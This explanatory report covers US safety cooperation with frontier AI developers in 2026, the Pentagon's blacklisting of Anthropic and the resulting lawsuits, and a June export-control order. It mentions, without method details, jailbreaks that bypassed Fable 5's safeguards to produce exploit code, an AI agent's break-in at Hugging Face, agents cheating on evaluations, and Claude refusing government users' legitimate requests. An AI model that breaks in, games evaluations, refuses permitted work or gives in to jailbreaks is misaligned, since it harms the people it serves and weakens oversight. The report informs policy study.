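# Keeping AI safety cooperation alive when a developer and its government are in conflict

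## How AI developers and governments cooperate on safety

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments want to know what those models can do before the public gets them, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. But the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer can run a model months before anyone outside sees it, and it has the versions without safeguards and the logs when something goes wrong. In the United States, officials mostly get this evidence by asking for it, because safety channels (the regular routes by which a developer and a government exchange safety information or test models) are largely voluntary there.

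The government at the other end of those channels also buys AI, controls its export and has political disputes with its developers. In 2026, all three affected Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. In June, a Commerce Department export-control directive restricting foreign nationals' access to the technology forced two Anthropic models offline. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were testing Anthropic's models. People who work on AI policy now disagree about whether safety channels need insulation from such disputes, meaning rules that keep a channel working and stop either side from using its contents against the other during an unrelated dispute.

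### What passes between them

In pre-release testing, a developer gives a government or outside body access to a model and its safeguards before the public can use it. The main American recipient has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses a question about making a pathogen, the tester can't learn whether it could have answered, and somebody will eventually find a way around the refusal. The government therefore receives the most dangerous version of the model. No federal law requires a developer to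 provide any of this access.

Developers file incident reports to notify an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its developer's control. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, as Axios noted in *Scoop* (September 9, 2026), and has not settled what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. Some states have their own laws, but these did not cover an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The industry has no formal process either, so American developers have considerable discretion over whether to tell federal officials about a serious incident.

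Reporting is less orderly for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A customer, a rival or a government tester may find one, and the developer needs to hear about it to fix the model. The government may also want to hear about it if the flaw could enable something dangerous. Either side may have threat information to share, such as signs that a hacking group is using a model. CAISI's agreements provide for information-sharing in general terms, and one aim is voluntary product improvement. But no federal AI statute requires anyone to share this information, and it has no settled recipient. Axios pointed out in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that when Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

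Joint research is slower and less delicate. CAISI staff and developers agree to work together on best practice and ways to measure models, with no fixed schedule. The center's research blog has covered how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is a problem for everyone who runs evaluations.

### The CAISI agreements

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

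The two agreements survived the change of government, but CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST attributed the changes to directives from the secretary of commerce and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. The agreements last as long as both sides want them to, and either side can reopen the terms.

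On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and research, and they support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

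Interagency testing makes technical sense because much of the government's expertise on weapons and state hacking sits outside Commerce. It also means that a developer who gives CAISI a model without safeguards cannot assume that only CAISI's staff will see what the model does. NIST's announcement does not mention a use restriction (a rule limiting the purposes for which a government may use information a company has reported), though the agreements themselves may include one. The announcement disappeared from the government's website within days, and ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story, found no clear reason why.

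A company can decline to cooperate with the government on safety, though doing so brings some public pressure. In June 2026 the White House called on Meta to submit its models for review, noting that OpenAI, Google and others already did. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, described Meta as under pressure to join a voluntary program.

CAISI appears to have no statute of its own. Congress created NIST and gave it authority over measurement and standards, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's own account of its mandate, cites no act of Congress. (The center was renamed CAISSI later in 2026.) FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte was sponsoring a bill to codify the center around January 2026, which suggests that Congress had not already done so. Without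 a statute, a commerce secretary can undo the center by direction, which is how an earlier secretary set it up. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that CAISI needs formal authorization and that its mission needs protection from political turnover.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

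President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a second, more secretive structure alongside CAISI's. The administration had shelved an earlier draft in May. Before that, some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that both the draft and the final text rule out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

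The order gives the central role to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines which models are above the threshold, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

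A company developing a model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organizations that get early access for purposes such as hardening critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, although some press accounts describe them as running up to the public release, which comes later.

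The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party able to catch errors. It also finds no public criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. It proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. These centers already hold Defense Department contracts and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, a company in conflict with the Pentagon might not consider a Pentagon contractor independent.

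The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The word "use" is the closest the order comes to a use restriction, and its meaning depends on how the framework defines it. It could be read as a promise that test results will be used only for testing, or merely as a bar on copying the model. Under a closing provision, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A developer whose test results appeared in an unrelated dispute would therefore need some other legal basis, such as a signed agreement.

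The order also set up a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Participants coordinate their scanning for software vulnerabilities, check that the flaws they find are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. When the administration announced the clearinghouse in July, under the name Gold Eagle, it was already operating. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This is probably the easiest channel for a developer to use during a conflict with the government, because the flaws its model finds are mostly in other people's software and reporting them usually doesn't mean admitting a fault of its own.

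### A framework that exists but is not public

The deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1, sixty days after June 2. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios the framework was complete by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House did not publish the final version. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

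What outsiders know of the contents comes from people who attended White House meetings, where the hosts did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report of August 4, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models only, those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It has no clear definition of either condition.
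- During the 30-day review the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can reach them and log who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would do the reviewing, with no single office in charge.
- At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their release form and not early versions.

The access logs help keep safety cooperation separate from other disputes. If a company suspected that someone had taken its model or test results for another purpose, the log would be the first place to look. However, these arrangements may not be firm. By September, sources told Axios that it was still unclear who has access to the models, who reviews them and how a developer should approach the government. The framework also had no process for public incident reporting.

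Critics objected to the secrecy for different reasons. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His description has some merit, even though the order plainly bans licensing. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that wants contracts or export permissions from the government may not feel free to decline.

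The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

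At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan left the self-regulatory approach in place. As the title suggests, the commitment is morally rather than legally binding. Still, Anthropic's signature shows that a company can reach a safety agreement with the White House while it is on the Pentagon's blacklist.

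### One government, several roles

A developer that cooperates with the US government on safety is dealing with a government that tests AI models, buys them, enforces rules and pursues political goals, often within a single department.

| Part of government | Part in safety work | Other dealings with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI tests models and is industry's main point of contact | Administers export controls; issued the June 2026 directive |
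| Defense | The NSA decides which models are covered | Buys AI; blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier |
| Treasury | Houses Gold Eagle; helps design the framework | Its secretary took Amazon's concerns about Anthropic |
| Homeland Security | CISA helps design the framework and supports Gold Eagle | Helps agencies and infrastructure operators get access to covered models |
| White House | Oversees the framework; reportedly co-manages CAISI | Sets AI policy and bargains with company leaders |

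The Commerce Department is the clearest case. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, answers to the same secretary as NIST, which includes CAISI. If the department's testers find that a model is dangerous, they can tell its enforcers without going outside the department. The public may want this arrangement when the finding is sound, but it also gives a developer a reason to hesitate over how much to show the testers.

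The roles overlap even more at the Pentagon. The order gives the secretary's authority over frontier models to the NSA's director, and the secretary, Pete Hegseth, heads the department that blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon's testing role could have been larger. In May, the White House cyber office was developing a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). None of this shows that anyone at the NSA has skewed a determination to favor the department in a dispute, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished.

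CAISI, meanwhile, has moved closer to the White House. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. By October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them. Both claims come from The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

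In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). According to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center by then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The move is defensible, since test results are of little use if they never reach the people making decisions. The drawback is that the testers now work for people whose job includes managing the president's relations with the companies under test. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

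### Three kinds of conflict

How much trouble these overlapping roles cause depends on what the two sides are fighting about.

Some conflicts are over contract terms, such as the price of a product and what the customer may do with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began this way, over limits the company placed on military uses of its models. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't help settle who is right about a contract. An official who threatens to end testing to win such a dispute, or a company that threatens to withhold a model from testers, is using testing as leverage to force a concession on the contract. The case for keeping testing separate from the conflict is easiest to make in contract disputes, because neither side loses anything it was entitled to.

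Cooperation is harder when the conflict is over a model's danger, because the safety information is itself in dispute. The export-control directive of June 2026 followed a reported flaw in a model's safeguards. If officials learn from a test that a model can do serious damage, and do nothing because the test was confidential, they have wasted the test. But a developer that expects its disclosure to take a product off the market has reason to disclose less, or later. Barring the government from acting on what it learns would defeat the purpose of sharing the information, so any workable rule can only partly shield disclosures from government action, and people can reasonably disagree about how far that protection should go.

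Other conflicts are political, where the grievance is with the company or the people who run it. A source told Axios that Hegseth has been public about his disdain for Anthropic. In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to make a former Anthropic researcher the director of CAISI, though it is unclear whether the Anthropic connection was the reason. No particular concession would settle such a conflict. Restrictions on the use of information also do little, because officials who control a channel can let it decline without misusing anything shared through it, for example by leaving the director's post empty or changing who reports to whom.

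Disputes tend to mix safety concerns with politics. An official who already dislikes a company will probably find its incident reports more alarming than a rival's, and a company facing a restriction on a risky model has an incentive to call the restriction political.

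## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its effect on safety work

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using its own versions, called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed many uses that Anthropic forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat those two limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin lists these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also details what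 followed.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

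Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI had made things possible that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

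Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with any other agency, or it might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defense requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin pointed out, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. The threat to Anthropic's work with other agencies was plainly leverage, because those agencies had no part in the disputed contract.

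Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and agencies like it. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order that boycott.

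The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached an agreement. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using them, including in Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by Palantir. In early October the BBC reported that the phase-out was complete.

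### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth acted under two procurement laws that use similar terms for the same danger. Each law has its own process for court challenges, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
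| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
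| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on September 25 |

The wording partly explains the different results. Judge Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to hidden acts, such as a supplier slipping malicious code into a system. Openly insisting on a contract term is different, and she wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

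The 2018 law does not mention an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its interpretation from a dictionary, when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat.

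The judges also disagreed about what the danger was. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. According to that evidence, the deployed model does not change, the company cannot see the prompts, and a new version is installed only after the Pentagon and outside cloud providers have tested it. The government did not rebut any of this. Michael's court declaration of March 17 still raised the possibility of a shutdown mid-operation, but his declaration a week later dealt only with updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" some future version, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin concluded that the only remaining concern specific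 to Anthropic was the government's lack of trust in it.

Katsas traced the risk to the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude. The majority wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

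Judge Lin had considered what appear to be the same episodes and treated them as much less serious. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode over the military operation was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

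These incidents are poor evidence that Anthropic meant any harm, but somewhat better evidence that a model trained to refuse some requests may refuse the wrong one. A military buyer could reasonably worry about that, though any developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests creates some of this risk. Under the majority's reasoning, a safeguard can itself support a finding of supply-chain risk, at least when its developer has also refused the buyer's terms. The majority illustrated this with Anthropic's explanations of its safety training, including Amodei's account of the written "constitution" that Claude learns to follow.

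### Retaliation or a rejected contract term

The two rulings disagree most about the government's motive. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, and both courts had to decide whether that had happened.

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute, based largely on the sequence of events. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the product and cleared the company for classified work. Nobody raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government punished Anthropic one day after Amodei's public statement, in posts that attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Even Michael, in his memorandum, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

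The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It added that officials who wanted to punish speech would hardly have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks. She reasoned that if Michael thought on March 4 that a deal was close, he could not seriously have believed two days earlier that the company was a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. She thought the officials were willing to do business with Anthropic quietly after making an example of it.

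The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for favoring more regulation of AI. The two courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a designation along with the president's government-wide ban and the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. An order that makes the housing finance regulator stop using Claude looks much more like punishment than a customer's decision to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Still, both designations came from the same officials in the same week, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons before the D.C. Circuit also came largely from an under secretary's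 memorandum.

The courts also disagreed on procedure. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic before blacklisting it, because the situation was not urgent. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, which section 3252 requires him to do. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then gave it a fair chance to contest the decision.

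Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she disagreed over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that would be an odd ground for dissent, so a "not" has probably dropped out. Her remarks at the hearing in May also suggest she thought Anthropic did not meet it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her colleagues were already concerned about reliability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson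 would have required the Pentagon to show some sign of bad intent, while the majority thought it enough that the product was unpredictable and the Pentagon distrusted the vendor.

The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on security more than Judge Lin had. When the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she looked for a specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model and found none.

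### Where the cases stand

For now, Judge Lin's ruling blocks the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic, because the ruling does not oblige anyone to buy from the company and she said explicitly that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported at the time of the ruling that the government was expected to appeal.

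On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's petition argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is clearly possible.

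### What happened to the safety channels

Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. The order did not mention testing. A government laboratory that tests a model for dangerous capabilities is not obviously a user or a customer, so each agency had to decide what the order covered. Many acted within hours. The order had full force for only about four weeks, because Judge Lin suspended it with a preliminary injunction on March 26. Any work that continued after that date had a court's protection, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the injunction.

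The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, said in May that the center's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing". That is the best public evidence that their testing agreement survived, but it does not rule out a pause in March. Judge Lin found that various Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems early that month. She did not name the offices, and she held that the department's steps did not amount to a final decision to cut ties. Her account of the agencies' records includes no instruction to CAISI to stop testing. Most likely the center kept testing, or stopped only briefly, while other parts of the department removed Claude. This is an inference, because neither CAISI nor Anthropic has published a log of tests by date.

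The clearest interruption on record was at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread. In early March, it told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models. It also issued stop-work orders to the company. Anthropic had earlier taken part in a government evaluation of whether its models would give away nuclear information. The agency is one of the few able to judge such answers properly, because testers without classified weapons knowledge can't easily tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one.

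The agency's instruction was broad enough to cover safeguards work, but Judge Lin's order does not identify the projects that stopped. Some may have been ordinary software use. It is also unclear whether or when the work resumed. The injunction removed the legal basis for the pause but did not order any agency to restart a project.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the blacklist applied to it more directly than to CAISI. Yet in April, after Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos, the NSA began deploying it, according to news reports that the company submitted to the court. The White House budget office was reportedly drawing up rules to let other agencies use it too. The D.C. Circuit had left the section 4713 exclusion in force that same month. The 180-day removal period might explain why an agency kept using an old model, but it hardly explains why one would adopt a new one, so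 someone in the government presumably made an exception.

The reports describe deployment, which could mean that NSA analysts were using Mythos to find software flaws. They do not show whether the agency was also assessing the model's dangers and reporting back to Anthropic, or whether access continued after the Pentagon finished its phase-out in September. The safest conclusion is that the blacklist did not keep Mythos out of the NSA in the spring. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

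Anthropic also kept talking to officials outside any formal testing program. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, its most sensitive model, and later gave government partners access despite the blacklist. On April 17, less than two months after Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences, Amodei met White House officials for talks that an Anthropic executive described in a sworn declaration as "productive and constructive". Anthropic had good commercial and legal reasons to look cooperative, and the government badly wanted to use Mythos for cyber defense. With a less useful model, the company might not have kept as much contact with officials.

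Before the dispute, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model ahead of deployment with prompts that resembled real missions. Anthropic did not supervise these tests, but it received feedback and answered requests. Once the Pentagon stopped installing Claude, it had no reason to run them. No document records the end of this testing, but it follows from the phase-out unless another part of the department, such as the NSA, has taken over the work. A testing program attached to a purchase is probably the easiest kind to lose in a contract dispute, because it can end without anyone deciding to cancel it.

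As far as the public record shows, the government did not use confidential safety information to justify blacklisting Anthropic. Judge Lin described Michael's memorandum as the government's entire rationale, and the memorandum's complaints concern the negotiations, the press coverage and guesses about how the technology works. Nothing she describes in it came from a CAISI test or an incident report. The certified record does include Amodei's public January essay on AI risk. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

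In September the Commerce Secretary and the Pentagon disagreed about whether Anthropic was a trusted company. The Pentagon maintained, as it had in court, that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". CAISI answers to the Commerce Department and the NSA to the Pentagon, so the two agencies were working under departments that disagreed about the company.

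## How a reported safeguard flaw led to the June 2026 export-control order

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was on better terms with most of the government outside the Pentagon and was consulting federal agencies about who should get its most powerful models. In June, a reported flaw in one model's safeguards led the Commerce Department to force two of these models offline about a day after senior officials heard of the flaw.

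### Before the launch

Both models were developed from Mythos, which can find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. In April it gave the model to 12 partners, and then to about 40 more US companies, under Project Glasswing, a program for patching important software before attackers find the flaws.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Glasswing had already damaged trust. The administration had approved a list of 111 more organizations, many overseas, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA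 was pressing for emergency export controls before the June models came out, so the idea predated the report of a flaw.

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. It gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

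The US government, the UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together tested these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Anthropic disclosed that the UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief testing window, and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the UK AISI's progress in stronger terms. Citing Anthropic's own documentation, it reports that the UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

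A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company told the government several times it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and that the government did not object. The testing had no agreed pass mark. President Trump had signed the executive order on testing frontier models only a week earlier, and officials had not yet written the framework it called for.

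### Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and was one of the original Glasswing partners. An investor in a company has little to gain from having that company's best product taken off the market, which makes the warning somewhat more credible. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the government and has reasons to stay on good terms with it.

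Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on June 11, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Both accounts could be true. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

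Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, but it did not report what they said. CAISI could have reproduced Amazon's result and tried the same method on other models, but nobody has publicly reported that it did so before the order.

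### The calls and the letter of June 12

The two sides agree that they talked for hours on Friday, June 12, but not on what Anthropic had a chance to do.

The administration says officials spent the day trying to persuade the company to act. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the government then "reluctantly" imposed controls. Other officials called the controls a last resort. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

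According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Its executives argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

Both accounts may be mostly accurate. Anthropic did decline to withdraw the model when officials asked. But 90 minutes is too short to build and test a new safeguard, so in practice the only way to meet the deadline was to take the models offline.

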